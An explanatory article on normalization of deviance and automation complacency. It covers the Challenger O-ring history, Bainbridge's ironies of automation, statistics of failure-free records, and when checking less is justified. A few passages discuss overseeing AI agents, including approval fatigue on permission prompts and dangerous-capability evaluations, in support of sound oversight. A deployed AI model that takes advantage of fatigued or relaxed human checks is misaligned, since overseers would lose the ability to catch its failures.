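# Normalization of Deviance and Complacency in People Who Oversee Reliable Automation

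## What the two terms mean and how they are related

Normalization of deviance and automation complacency are two ways people come to rely too much on a system that has long worked well. In normalization of deviance, the people in an organization who run a risky technology gradually come to accept results they first counted as warnings under their own standards. Automation complacency occurs when an individual, such as a pilot or plant operator, checks an automatic system too little to catch its failures. Both terms describe overseers, the people or bodies whose job is to watch a system, notice when it goes wrong, and step in.

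In the common pattern, a system works week after week, and its overseer starts to check it less often or less closely. Then something odd happens, such as a reading outside the predicted range. Nothing bad follows, so the overseer finds an explanation and carries on. The overseer compares the next odd reading with the last one instead of the original design, so it looks ordinary. This can happen without anyone being lazy or dishonest. The overseer may even be right at every step, since many systems that have worked for years need less checking than they did on the first day.

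An anomaly is behaviour that departs from predictions based on the design or the rules, whether or not it causes harm. A near miss is an event that could have ended in serious harm but did not, partly by luck.

### Normalization of deviance

The sociologist Diane Vaughan coined the phrase "normalization of deviance" while studying the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart after rubber seals in a booster joint failed. In *Targets for Firefighting Safety*, written for wildland firefighters, Vaughan (1997) explained that engineers and managers "normalized" a result when they first saw it as a sign of possible danger and then, after consideration, officially reinterpreted it as "acceptable and non-deviant".

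Vaughan (2004), in *Theorizing disaster*, describes a sequence that recurred across shuttle launches. Engineers found damage after a flight, flagged it as a possible danger, analysed it, and reclassified it as an acceptable risk based on that analysis. When the shuttle flew again and returned safely, their decision became a precedent for the next one. The first acceptance mattered most because it set the standard against which engineers judged later damage. Each decision looked sensible on its own, and it became clear only in hindsight where they were leading.

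In its report on the loss of a second shuttle, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) compared engineers' "experience base", the body of past results they treated as familiar, to an elastic waistband. When an anomaly did not end in catastrophe, engineers added it to the base as evidence in favour of flying. A near miss could therefore count as a success, and the range of damage they considered familiar kept expanding.

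Vaughan argues that capable people missed the drift partly because of how the warnings arrived. A signal was mixed when several clean flights followed a bad one, and weak when the damage seemed to depend on a freak circumstance that nobody expected to recur. Once damage appeared on every flight, engineers took its regularity as proof that they understood the joint.

People most often misunderstand how normalization of deviance relates to rules. The "deviance" is a departure from what the design predicted, or from what outsiders would tolerate, rather than from the insiders' own rules. Vaughan set out to write about misconduct and closely studied the three most controversial rule violations that the official inquiry had attributed to NASA. In the thirteenth month of the project, she discovered that all three actions complied with NASA's rules. The insiders believed they were safe. The inquiry's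 members had, for example, taken "waiving" a launch constraint to mean ignoring it, but at NASA a waiver was a signed document that allowed an exception after an extra review.

The popular usage is looser. Schneier, in *IT Security and the Normalization of Deviance*, reproduces a widely copied definition in which people grow so accustomed to deviant behaviour that they no longer notice it, although they "far exceed their own rules for the elementary safety". A 2014 aircraft accident in which the pilots ignored checklists and procedures prompted his post. Such habitual rule-breaking is nearly the opposite of what Vaughan found in the NASA files, where people were following the rules. The remedy differs too, because penalties for breaking rules have little effect on people who are following them. Legal control of organizations relies heavily on punishment, and Vaughan, in *Rational Choice,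 Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations*, objects that this assumes people calculate the consequences of wrongdoing.

### Automation complacency

The word "complacency" entered aviation safety in the 1970s as a label for sorting incident reports. Pilots and controllers sent these reports to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, whose early findings were published by Billings, Lauber and colleagues (1976). Prinzel (2002), in *The Relationship of Self-Efficacy and Complacency in Pilot-Automation Interaction*, quotes the system's coding manual, which defined complacency as self-satisfaction that may lead to a lack of vigilance, based on an "unjustified assumption of satisfactory system state". In 1981 the human-factors researcher Earl Wiener called it "a psychological state characterized by a low index of suspicion" and proposed that researchers start studying it to help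 develop countermeasures. In a later summary of cockpit studies, Wiener reported that the equipment was highly reliable and worked as advertised, but that many pilots were still concerned about complacency.

Both definitions describe a state of mind but give no way to detect it. SKYbrary, an aviation safety reference site, reports critics' complaint that the literature keeps replacing one label with another, such as overconfidence, self-satisfaction or loss of situation awareness. Calling an air traffic controller self-satisfied explains no more than calling the controller complacent, because neither word explains how the feeling leads to a missed signal.

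Automation complacency, defined by what people do, is checking an automated system less than is needed to catch its failures, typically because it has been reliable and other tasks compete for attention. The competing tasks are important. *Nothing Can Go Wrong* (Gawron, 2019) relays an analysis by Jones and Endsley of 143 incidents reported to the NASA system between 1986 and 1992. Failure to monitor was the leading problem, and the most frequent reason for it was distraction by another task.

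A behavioural definition also makes complacency measurable through the detection rate, which is the share of actual failures that the overseer notices. However, it does not settle how much checking is enough. Someone with four instruments to watch cannot look at all of them all the time and will sometimes miss a failure even with a sensible routine, so one missed failure does not prove complacency.

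An accident's outcome alone does not show whether the crew was complacent, a problem that comes up constantly in accident reports. On August 16, 1987, a Northwest Airlines jet crashed just after takeoff from Detroit, and 154 people died. The crew had not extended the flaps and slats, the wing surfaces that give extra lift at low speed. They had not used the taxi checklist that would have exposed the omission, and the warning system that should have alerted them was not working. A broken warning system is a silent failure, meaning that it produces no alarm and is found only if someone checks. Prinzel attributes the accident partly to the crew's complacent reliance on automation. That may be right, but the same facts also fit a distracted crew that skipped a step.

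### What neither term covers

Researchers have names for several other ways oversight fails, and writers often confuse them. An operator might supervise an automatic system that doses chemicals into a water supply and has run for three years without trouble. The operator is complacent if, with a phone to answer and reports to file, they check the dosing panel only once an hour even though a fault could do damage in ten minutes.

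Suppose instead that the system recommends a higher dose, and the operator accepts it without looking at the water tests on the desk. This is automation bias, which means following an automated recommendation instead of looking for and weighing information oneself. Automation bias can occur only when there is a recommendation to follow, whereas a complacent overseer may simply not be looking.

An operator who does nothing but watch the panel may start to miss things after forty minutes. Psychologists call this decline of attention over a long watch the vigilance decrement. Rest helps because the decrement depends on how long the person has been watching, whereas complacency depends on how the machine has performed in the past, which rest doesn't change.

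The operator might also spot the fault at once but have lost the skill to run the dosing by hand, having not done so for three years. An operator who knows that the rules require a check every ten minutes and chooses to skip it is breaking a rule.

These problems overlap in practice, and one can contribute to another. But Gawron quotes Kaber and Endsley listing the vigilance decrement, over-trust in computers, loss of situation awareness (knowing what state the system is in) and decay of manual skill as separate consequences of taking a person out of active control. The distinction matters when choosing a remedy. Shorter shifts would help an operator who has been staring at the panel for forty minutes but do little for one who has stopped looking at it.

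### Supervisory control and the ironies of automation

Complacency mostly arises under what engineers call supervisory control, in which the machine does the work and the person watches, ready to intervene. Kaber and Endsley place supervisory control ninth on a ten-level scale of automation. At that level, the computer generates the options, selects one and carries it out, and the person shares only in the monitoring. At the tenth level, the person has no role.

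In *Ironies of Automation*, a short paper on industrial plants and flight decks, Bainbridge (1983) explained the problem with having people oversee automation. Designers often regard the operator as unreliable and try to remove the operator from the system. But they can automate only what they know how to automate, so the operator is left with an arbitrary set of tasks, essentially watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

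Taking over from automation requires practice. Physical skills fade without use. After a long period of only monitoring, an operator who could once move a process smoothly to a new level may overshoot and make it oscillate, and then cannot easily tell whether the original fault or the correction is the cause. Knowledge of the plant fades as well. Operators who run a plant by hand may arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process is doing, but an operator who has just been summoned by an alarm has no time for this. Something is probably already wrong by then, so the job requires more skill than usual even though the operator's skills have faded.

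Watching is no easier, since laboratory studies cited by Bainbridge found that even highly motivated people could not keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little was happening. Designers therefore add alarms, but then someone has to notice when the alarms stop working. Bainbridge argues that the operator will not notice if the automatics "have been operating acceptably for a long period". Making the operator keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A good automatic controller can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the trend is beyond control. When a computer makes decisions faster than a person can, and uses more variables, the person cannot check those decisions in real time and can only judge whether they look acceptable.

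As automation becomes more reliable, the person overseeing it gets less practice and has less reason to check it. Bainbridge's final irony is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

Bainbridge makes her case by argument, not experiment. She cites evidence for the half-hour limit, but none for the claim most relevant to complacency, that long acceptable operation dulls monitoring. Her general diagnosis has held up, though. Three decades later, *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* reviewed case studies from three fields and found that technology had become faster and more reliable while the ironies remained. This is consistent with her view that greater reliability makes the problem worse.

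### Trust and the track record

In the research that Prinzel summarizes, people at first base their trust in a machine on how predictably it behaves. Their trust often drops after a malfunction, then recovers and keeps growing as long as the machine doesn't malfunction again. Long periods without failure may therefore lead people to trust the machine more and monitor it poorly.

Growing trust is not a mistake in itself. The ideal is calibrated trust, which matches how reliable the system is in the current conditions. Someone who double-checks every sum on a pocket calculator trusts it too little and wastes time. A system's record comes from particular conditions, so a hundred good flights in warm weather may give an engineer little evidence about a flight on a cold morning.

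A failure-free record can also be misleading, because it means only that nobody observed a failure, and some may have gone unnoticed. Suppose a system produces 1,000 results and ten of them contain silent failures. An overseer who carefully examines every result can find all ten, but one who examines only ten results, picked at random, has about a 90 percent chance of finding none. Relaxed checking can therefore produce a clean record that seems to justify checking even less.

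To tell whether trust built on a track record exceeds the evidence, one must know both how closely the overseer checks the system and how often it really fails. Experimenters can arrange this by planting failures and counting how many of them people catch. Accident investigators cannot, and their sample is biased because they study organizations whose trust turned out to be misplaced, not those that relaxed their checks and were right to do so.

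### Organizations that judge, individuals who watch

The evidence on normalization of deviance and the evidence on complacency come from very different situations. The shuttle cases concern organizations judging hardware. Engineers examined the damaged parts, wrote reports, held reviews and decided, over months and years, what the damage meant. Complacency research concerns individuals watching machines, often for an hour or two, with other tasks to do. The shuttle engineers saw the anomaly and reinterpreted it, whereas a complacent operator misses it. A finding about one therefore does not necessarily apply to the other. For example, an alarm that makes an operator look at the panel would not have helped engineers who were already studying the damage.

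Normalization of deviance and complacency can still reinforce each other. An organization decides how many people watch a system, what else they have to do, and which checks are compulsory. Failures that those people miss never get into the organization's records, so the system looks more reliable than it is.

Both problems can arise with AI agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks by taking actions such as running commands or editing files. ufried's *AI and the ironies of automation* applies Bainbridge's paper to office work in which agents do the job and a human operator monitors them. An agent often has to ask a person to approve an action before taking it, and each such request is called a permission prompt. People who have approved many prompts may pay less attention to the next one, a decline in individuals known as approval fatigue. The organization faces a separate question,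 which is whether to stop requiring the prompts because nothing has gone wrong so far.

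## What a run without failures proves, and when it justifies checking less

An organization that wants to drop a check because nothing has gone wrong is assuming that the failure rate must by now be low. A record without failures does put an upper limit on the failure rate, and we can calculate how fast that limit falls as the record grows with simple arithmetic.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each run, and the runs are independent of one another. The chance that one run is clean is 1 − p, so the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)^n. If p is large, a long clean record would take remarkable luck. To get a ceiling, set that luck at 5 percent and solve for p:

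(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

After n runs without a failure, we can calculate a 95 percent upper confidence bound on the failure rate. Any rate above this bound would produce a record this clean less than one time in twenty. For more than a couple of dozen runs, the bound is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. This shortcut is called the rule of three. A hundred clean runs give a bound of about 3 percent, and a thousand give about 0.3 percent.

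The bound is not an estimate of the failure rate, which may be much lower or even zero. It also doesn't mean that the rate has a 95 percent chance of being below the bound, because that claim would require specifying how likely each rate was before the runs began.

The space shuttle flew 24 times before the Challenger disaster without losing a crew. Putting n = 24 into the formula gives 11.7 percent, so the flight record alone was compatible with losing a shuttle on about one flight in nine. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, the physicist Richard Feynman reported that NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at 1 in 100,000, while its working engineers put it at roughly 1 in 100. It would have taken about 300,000 flights without a loss, or more than 800 years of daily launches, to support the managers' figure from the flight record alone.

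Twenty-four flights without a failure did little to show whether the managers or the engineers were right. If the true risk was 1 in 100 per flight, as the engineers estimated, there was still a 79 percent chance of a clean record. If it was 1 in 100,000, as the managers estimated, a clean record was almost certain. Someone who began by thinking the two estimates equally likely should have ended at 56 to 44 in favour of the managers.

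A record that includes a failure can still support a claim about the failure rate, but it takes more runs. *CORE-RL* (2026), which deals with certifying control software that has learned by trial and error, calculates that showing a failure rate below 5 percent with 90 percent confidence takes 45 test runs with no failures, 77 with one or 105 with two. *ANI-Gamut* (2026), a benchmark for the reliability of AI agents that act on networks, uses the rule of three to plan its experiments. Claiming that an agent does damage less than 1 percent of the time requires a few hundred runs without damage in every condition tested.

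### What NASA later concluded about the early flights

Near the end of the shuttle program, NASA estimated how dangerous the early flights had been. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) applied the agency's risk model, which by then drew on 30 years of flights and two accidents, to the shuttle as it stood at earlier dates. *First shuttle flights had 1 in 9 chance of tragedy* (Pearlman, 2011) relayed a newspaper account of the results: a 1 in 9 chance of catastrophe on each of the first nine missions, and 1 in 10 on each of the next 16, the last of which was Challenger. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) gives 1 in 12 for the first flight. The accounts disagree slightly, but all these figures are below the 11.7 percent ceiling, so the clean record had never ruled them out.

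If the odds in the newspaper account were right, NASA had about a 7 percent chance of making 24 clean flights in a row. Either NASA had been lucky or the later estimates are somewhat high, and the flights alone are not enough to tell which.

Hamlin also found that the risk did not fall appreciably over the first 25 flights, because nobody had dealt with its main causes. The clean flights still made managers more confident in the shuttle. The risk fell in steps, mostly after the accidents had made those causes obvious. Benjamin and colleagues estimate that the redesign after Challenger reduced the risk by about 40 percent, and the changes after Columbia by about 35 percent.

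John Shannon, the shuttle program's manager in 2011, told the newspaper that "there was no way to know at the time" what the real risk was. He has a point, since Benjamin and colleagues estimate that even a detailed risk assessment just before the Challenger flight would have put the risk about five times too low. But people at the time could have known that they had no grounds for 1 in 100,000. They also had other evidence. Jones, in *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis*, recounts that an early study found a launch failure rate of about 1 in 40 for solid-fuel boosters, and that NASA replaced this with an assumed 1 in 1,000 or even 1 in 10,000.

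### The odds on the next run

An overseer deciding whether to check the next run wants to know the chance that it will fail. Answering that takes a Bayesian calculation, which starts from a prior (a statement of how likely each failure rate seemed before the first run) and updates it with the record. The simplest prior is uniform, meaning that it treats every failure rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After n clean runs, the updated weight on each rate p is (n + 1)(1 − p)^n. Averaging over those weights gives two short formulas:

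Chance that the next run fails = 1/(n + 2)

Chance that the next m runs are all clean = (n + 1)/(n + m + 1)

After 24 clean flights, the first formula gives a 1 in 26 chance, or 3.8 percent, that the next one will fail. After 1,000 clean runs, that chance falls to about 1 in 1,000, but the second formula gives the chance of another 1,000 clean runs as 1,001/2,001, or about even. A company that has completed 1,000 tasks without a failure and plans 9,000 more has only a 10 percent chance of getting through all of them without one.

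In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) derive the same result for continuous running. If a program has run for t hours without failing, and the observer knows nothing else about it, there is a 50% chance that it will run for another t hours without failing.

A defender of the system can fairly object that the uniform prior puts the chance of failure on the first run at one half, which hardly anyone believes of a machine that competent engineers have designed and tested. But stronger priors soon outweigh the evidence. Suppose the managers' confidence in the shuttle was equivalent to 100,000 imaginary clean flights. They would have put the risk of the first launch at 1 in 100,002, and after 24 real flights at 1 in 100,026. They would have learned essentially nothing from the flights, because their estimate would still rest on what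 they believed at the start.

A different prior allows for the possibility that the system cannot fail. If an observer gives that possibility a 50% chance and otherwise treats all failure rates as equally likely, the risk that the next run fails after 24 clean runs is 1 in 676. So the same record can lead to an estimated risk of 1 in 26, 1 in 676 or 1 in 100,026. When two people read a short clean record very differently, they are usually disagreeing about their priors.

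History offers some guidance on how strong a prior people can justify, since the calculated risk of a new design has tended to be several times too low. Benjamin and colleagues compared the actual early risk of several technologies with the part of it that came from known causes. The total was about ten times the known part for the Soviet Molniya and Soyuz rockets, and about three times for the American Atlas. For Delta the two were about equal, because its builders had started from an older rocket, Thor, which failed in half of its first ten launches, and replaced the parts that had proved unreliable. Nuclear power was closer to Atlas. Its three core-melt accidents in about 15,000 reactor-years are a rate of 1 in 5,000, four times the 1 in 20,000 that an influential safety study had predicted.

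### Systems that must almost never fail

Some systems have to be so reliable that no feasible record could prove it. The long-standing target for critical equipment in civil aviation is fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the 50:50 rule, an observer with no prior knowledge would have to watch a program run without failure for a billion hours, about 114,000 years, before giving it even odds of lasting another billion. Littlewood and Strigini also consider someone who wants a median time to failure of a million hours but will test for only a thousand. That person essentially has to believe the program meets the target before testing it.

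Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, reached the same conclusion from classical statistics. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission. Testers running a single copy would wait about 1.14 million years on average to see it fail. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait for the first failure would be about 114 years.

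Fixing faults as they appear has diminishing returns, because the faults that cause failures most often tend to appear first. Later faults take longer to find, and fixing them improves the program less. Littlewood and Strigini show this with data from a command and control system. By the 40th failure, the total testing time was 22 times the expected time to the next failure. By the 130th, it was 70 times. Butler and Finelli extrapolated the trend for one program and estimated that finding the last bug they needed to remove would take about 340,000 years.

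Littlewood and Strigini (2011) looked back after two decades in a newsletter article, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*. They stood by their basic message but complained that people were citing them for a fixed numerical limit they had never set. How much reliability anyone can show depends on the system and on how much testing they can afford, and cheaper computers had made very long simulated tests possible. With enough simulated runs, the main doubt becomes whether the test itself can be trusted, especially the procedure that marks each output right or wrong.

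Researchers have since tried to make the choice of prior less arbitrary. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), a study of self-driving cars, uses a method called conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only what they can defend, for example that they are 80 percent confident the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. The method then uses the prior that fits this statement and leads to the most pessimistic conclusion. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) extends the method to runs that may not be independent. It also rejects the shortcut of hoping that a self-driving car's software contains no faults at all, which may be reasonable for simple protection software but not for a car that relies on machine learning.

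### Conditions the arithmetic takes for granted

All these formulas apply only if future runs resemble past ones. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a program's reliability can be defined only for a particular environment, and that the same operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another. They knew of no way to measure how similar two environments are.

Repeating the same tasks can make a run without failures look like stronger evidence than it is. If a program always gives the same output for the same input, running each of 100 tasks ten times yields 1,000 clean results but only 100 independent pieces of evidence. The ceiling on the failure rate is then 3 percent, ten times the 0.3 percent that 1,000 independent results would give.

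A small difference in how a system is deployed can matter just as much. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) analyses tests of whether an AI agent could complete a dangerous task with several stages, in which evaluators start the agent at each stage in turn. Suppose a task has four stages, the agent fails all ten attempts at each, and the developer wants the chance of it completing the whole task to stay below 1 percent. At 97.5 percent confidence, these results support that claim for up to 169 attempts if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, but for only 10 if it keeps its progress. Both figures also assume that the agent does no better at any stage in real use than it did in the test, which the test cannot show.

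The formulas also assume that the system stays the same. Benjamin and colleagues report that when NASA stopped using Freon to apply the foam on the shuttle's external tank, debris strikes increased and the total risk rose by about 80 percent. The flights before the change were a poor guide to the flights after it. Software changes much more often. Littlewood and Strigini cite evidence that in some large systems with a long history of repairs, the next fix is as likely to make things worse as better. Restarting the count from zero after every update would be too harsh, since most of the system is still the same. But carrying the whole count forward assumes that the update did no harm, which needs separate justification.

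Finally, a clean record limits only the rate of failures that the overseer notices. If the overseer catches a fraction d of all failures, that rate is p × d, so the upper bound on p itself is about 3/(n × d). An overseer who catches half of the failures needs twice as many apparently clean runs to support the same claim, and one who catches one in a hundred needs a hundred times as many.

### What a count of successes leaves out

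In a tally of successes and failures, a flight that returned with scorched seals counts the same as one that returned in perfect condition. *Space Shuttle Program Legacy Report* (Johnson, 2012) lists problems with the gas seals in the solid rocket boosters on 14 of the 24 flights before the Challenger accident, including each of the last ten.

The risk from the seals depends on how often they let gas through and how often a leak leads to disaster. Gas got through on 58 percent of flights, so for the total risk from the seals to be as low as 1 in 100,000, no more than about 1 leak in 58,000 could lead to disaster. Those 14 flights with harmless leaks are too few to show that. From them, the formula above gives an upper limit of about 19 percent for the chance that a leak leads to disaster.

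The leaks therefore did little to change the ceiling on the total risk, which is around 11 percent either way. But they weakened the case for believing that the risk was far below the ceiling. That belief depended on understanding how the joint worked, and the joint was not working as its designers had predicted. An anomaly can sometimes be reassuring if engineers find its cause and show that it has a limit. Until they do, it is evidence against the prior belief that the risk is low, and nearly all the confidence people draw from a short clean record depends on that belief.

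### A record earned under supervision

Many systems build up their record while someone is checking them and correcting their mistakes, so the low rate of harm is due to both the system and the checks. Suppose a program that drafts payments makes a serious error in one case out of 1,000, and a reviewer catches 90 percent of these errors before any money moves. Harm then occurs in one case out of 10,000. After 5,000 cases, there is a 61 percent chance that no harm has occurred, and a manager who sees a clean record may conclude that the reviewer is unnecessary. Without the reviewer, the company should expect five harmful errors in the next 5,000 cases.

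The manager needs the evidence in the reviewer's log, which would show four or five corrections. But some interventions are harder to count. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, describe a monitor in a self-driving car that can overrule the planned movement and brake. If the car brakes and nothing happens, the braking may have prevented a crash or may have been pointless. Analysts have to use data logged before the braking to work out what would have happened without it, and the answer depends on their model. Salako and Muhammad also warn about logs that record only that the monitor failed, without recording whether it raised a false alarm or missed a real danger. Such logs can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions even when the analyst is trying to be cautious.

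The performance of the human reviewers often goes unmeasured. *READY or Not* (2026) calculates the reliability of AI agents in companies by adding together the cases an agent handles alone and the cases it passes to people. For the agent's own cases, it uses measured results with a statistical lower bound. For the others, it assumes a success rate for human review, with no statistical confidence attached. That assumption is at least explicit, while a company that only counts complaints makes a similar one without writing it down.

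### When checking less is the right decision

None of this means that an overseer should go on checking everything forever. Checks cost money and take up attention that may do more good elsewhere. Let c be the cost of checking one case, L the loss from a failure that gets through, d the chance that a check catches a failure, and p the failure rate. The check prevents a loss of L with probability p × d, so it pays for itself only while

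p × d × L > c

Suppose a check costs $2 and catches half of all failures, and a failure that gets through costs $100,000. The check breaks even at p = 0.00004, or one failure in 25,000 cases. Below that rate it costs more than it saves. By the rule of three, it takes about 75,000 clean cases to be 95 percent confident that the rate is that low. The answer depends heavily on the stakes:

| Loss from one failure | Failure rate at which a $2 check breaks even | Clean cases needed to support it |
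| --- | --- | --- |
| $1,000 | 1 in 250 | 750 |
| $100,000 | 1 in 25,000 | 75,000 |
| $10 million | 1 in 2.5 million | 7.5 million |

The case counts in the table are correct only if the clean cases really were clean. If the only evidence is that the same check found nothing, and that check catches half of all failures, the required counts double. An organization in the middle row would then need 150,000 apparently clean cases.

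There is a good argument that this standard is too demanding. Checking 150,000 cases costs $300,000, and if the true failure rate is one in a million, the checking prevents only about $7,500 of losses. The 95 percent ceiling is deliberately pessimistic. Someone trying to keep average costs down should instead use the average failure rate given the evidence. With the uniform prior, that average falls to 1 in 25,000 after about 25,000 truly clean cases, a third of the number in the table. An overseer with good independent reasons to trust the system can stop sooner. Someone who checks less on these grounds is not complacent. The researchers Moray and Inagaki made a similar argument when they proposed comparing operators' monitoring with an optimal schedule.

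Organizations can also reduce checking partially or gradually. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) proposes that experts first evaluate a pilot sample of an AI system's answers. The organization then uses their judgments to choose a rule for releasing some answers without human review. It sets a maximum error rate for those answers and a maximum chance that the rule will exceed that rate. The experts must judge answers that the rule would release, because these may have a different error rate from the system's answers as a whole. Salako and Muhammad describe a related approach to self-driving cars. Developers start with a limited deployment, which keeps the risk small while they have little evidence, and expand it as they accumulate a record of safe operation.

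The cost rule leaves out a benefit of checking. Besides preventing a loss today, a check can reveal that the failure rate has changed. Suppose the rate jumps to 1 percent after an update. An overseer who checks every case and catches half the failures will catch the first one after about 200 cases on average. An overseer who checks one case in 100 will need about 20,000, and by then around 200 failures will have occurred. Someone who has stopped checking will not find out this way. The case for keeping some checks is therefore strongest where the system changes often and its failures are hard to see, even if the cost rule would no longer justify each check on its own.

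### How weaker checks produce a cleaner record

The most serious problem with checking less because of a good record is that less checking makes the record look better. A shuttle that breaks apart is recorded however few inspectors are on duty, but silent failures are recorded only at a rate of p × d, where p is the rate at which they occur and d is the fraction detected. If d falls to a tenth of what it was, the record shows a tenth as many silent failures, even though the system is no more reliable.

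In the example of the $2 check, if the true failure rate is 1 in 5,000, five times the break-even rate, 50,000 cases will include about ten failures, and the overseer will catch about five. If the overseer then begins to skim, each check uses only 20 cents' worth of attention but catches one failure in 20 instead of one in two. The next 50,000 cases will again include about ten failures, but there is a 61 percent chance that the overseer will find none of them. Skimming saves the organization $90,000 on checking but lets through four or five more failures, at a cost of about $450,000, which may surface much later or in someone else's accounts.

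The cost rule can then make things worse. If managers mistake the observed failure rate for the true one, they will think the true rate has fallen from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000. Using the new figure in the rule, they calculate that each 20-cent check prevents only about 5 cents of losses, and they conclude that they should stop checking. In fact, each check still prevents about a dollar of losses. The managers have calculated correctly from real figures, but they have wrongly assumed that the overseer found every failure.

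Narrowing the definition of a failure lowers the recorded failure rate, just as looking less closely does. If reviewers stop recording errors that someone later corrected, they will record fewer failures even if they read every case as carefully as before.

To find the true failure rate, an organization has to divide the observed rate by d, the fraction of failures its checks catch. The record alone isn't enough to determine d, because five caught failures could be half of ten or a tenth of fifty. Someone has to measure d separately, for example by having a second person thoroughly recheck a random sample or by planting known errors, as experimenters do. With an estimate of d for each period, managers can tell whether a cleaner record reflects a better system or less careful checking.

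## Challenger: how O-ring damage came to be accepted

The engineers responsible for the space shuttle's boosters knew how often the seals were damaged. Ships recovered the spent rockets from the sea after nearly every flight, and engineers took them apart and measured how much rubber had burned away. Between 1981 and 1986, they came to accept more damage.

### The joint and its two seals

Each shuttle had two boosters, which were steel tubes filled with solid fuel. The contractor, Morton Thiokol, shipped them by rail in segments, which crews joined at the launch site. At each of these "field joints", a tongue on the rim of one segment fitted into a groove on the rim of the next. Two rubber O-rings, each about a quarter of an inch thick, ran around the joint to keep the hot gas in, and putty shielded them from the heat. Thiokol expected the pressure at ignition to push the first ring, called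 the primary, into the gap and seal it. If that failed, Thiokol expected the secondary ring behind it to seal the joint. A similar joint connected the nozzle to the rest of the booster.

A presidential commission chaired by William Rogers, a former Secretary of State, later traced the history of these seals. According to its *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986), neither Thiokol nor NASA expected hot gas to touch the rings, so the original standard was no damage.

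In a 1977 test, before the shuttle had flown, engineers filled a booster case with water at about one and a half times its working pressure, and the joint opened when it should have closed. An opening joint could leave the secondary ring out of contact with the metal. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, wrote that leaving the design unchanged was "unacceptable". Thiokol disagreed, pointing out that the rings had leaked only in the last of 20 cycles of pressure and release, according to *The Challenger Accident*, a chapter in NASA's history of the Marshall center. Full test firings of the motor then produced no leaks, and Marshall's managers kept the design.

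In 1980 NASA classified the joint as having a backup seal, while acknowledging in the same entry that nobody could verify the backup once the pressure passed 40 percent of its maximum. After further tests, Marshall reclassified the joint in December 1982 as a part with no backup, whose failure could destroy the shuttle. NASA's rules required a backup for such parts, so headquarters signed a waiver in March 1983, a week before the next launch. The waiver lowered the formal standard from two working seals to one, but most managers still believed that the secondary ring would work except in rare cases, and they kept citing it as a reason to fly.

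### From no damage to "allowable" damage

On the second flight, in November 1981, hot gas burned 0.053 inches into a primary O-ring, the deepest erosion in any field joint before Challenger. Before each launch, the contractor, Marshall and finally headquarters held flight readiness reviews, where they were supposed to discuss problems from earlier flights. The Rogers Commission's *Flight Readiness Review Treatment of O-ring Problems*, an appendix to its report, shows that nobody raised the burned ring in the reviews for the third flight. Marshall's engineers blamed a hole in the putty and expected to fix the problem by refrigerating the putty before assembly.

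Reviewers first dealt with erosion after the tenth flight, in February 1984, when gas burned rings in a field joint and a nozzle joint. Thiokol calculated that a jet of gas could remove at most 0.090 inches of rubber. In a laboratory test, a ring with 0.095 inches cut away had sealed at three times the motor's pressure. On March 8, the reviewers called erosion "acceptable" for the first time. The standard now allowed up to 0.090 inches of erosion, about 5 percent less than the test ring had survived.

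NASA's deputy administrator, Hans Mark, asked for a formal review of the joints, but the next flight could go ahead before it was finished. Marshall and Thiokol were due to finish the review by the end of May 1984 but did not deliver it until August 1985.

After the twelfth flight, in August 1984, engineers found soot behind a primary ring in a nozzle joint. Gas had briefly got past the ring before it sealed, which had not happened in a field or nozzle joint on any earlier flight. In the September reviews, Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, described erosion as "allowable" and said that the greatest possible erosion was less than the allowable amount. Engineers normally set allowable limits for loads that a part is designed to carry, and these rings were not designed to erode.

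The engineers also knew that one of their safety checks contributed to the damage. Before launch, crews blew gas between the two rings to see whether they held pressure. Because the putty could hide a faulty ring at low pressure, NASA raised the test pressure in stages from 50 to 200 pounds per square inch (psi). The higher pressure made more holes in the putty, and each hole could focus a jet of hot gas on a ring. In nozzle joints, the Rogers Commission found damage on 12 percent of flights at 50 psi, 56 percent at 100 and 88 percent at 200. NASA kept the higher pressure because it preferred rings it knew could seal, even if they were more likely to burn.

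### A cold launch and a seal that never sealed

The fifteenth flight took off on January 24, 1985, with its O-rings at 53°F, the coldest so far. Soot got past primary rings in two field joints and both nozzle joints, and heat reached a secondary ring for the first time. In one field joint, the grease between the rings was black over a 110-degree arc.

Thiokol told Marshall in February that low temperature had made such leaks more likely and that the next flight could behave the same way, but concluded that the condition was "not desirable but is acceptable". It also called the weather the "worst case temperature change in Florida history", which made a repeat seem unlikely. Mulloy took 18 pages of analysis to a board at Marshall on February 12. The version for the headquarters review nine days later was a single page that did not mention temperature. Mulloy cited the backup ring and the limited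 exposure to the gas as reasons for accepting the risk. The standard now allowed soot past the primary ring in a field joint, partly because of a backup that NASA had officially stopped relying on two years earlier.

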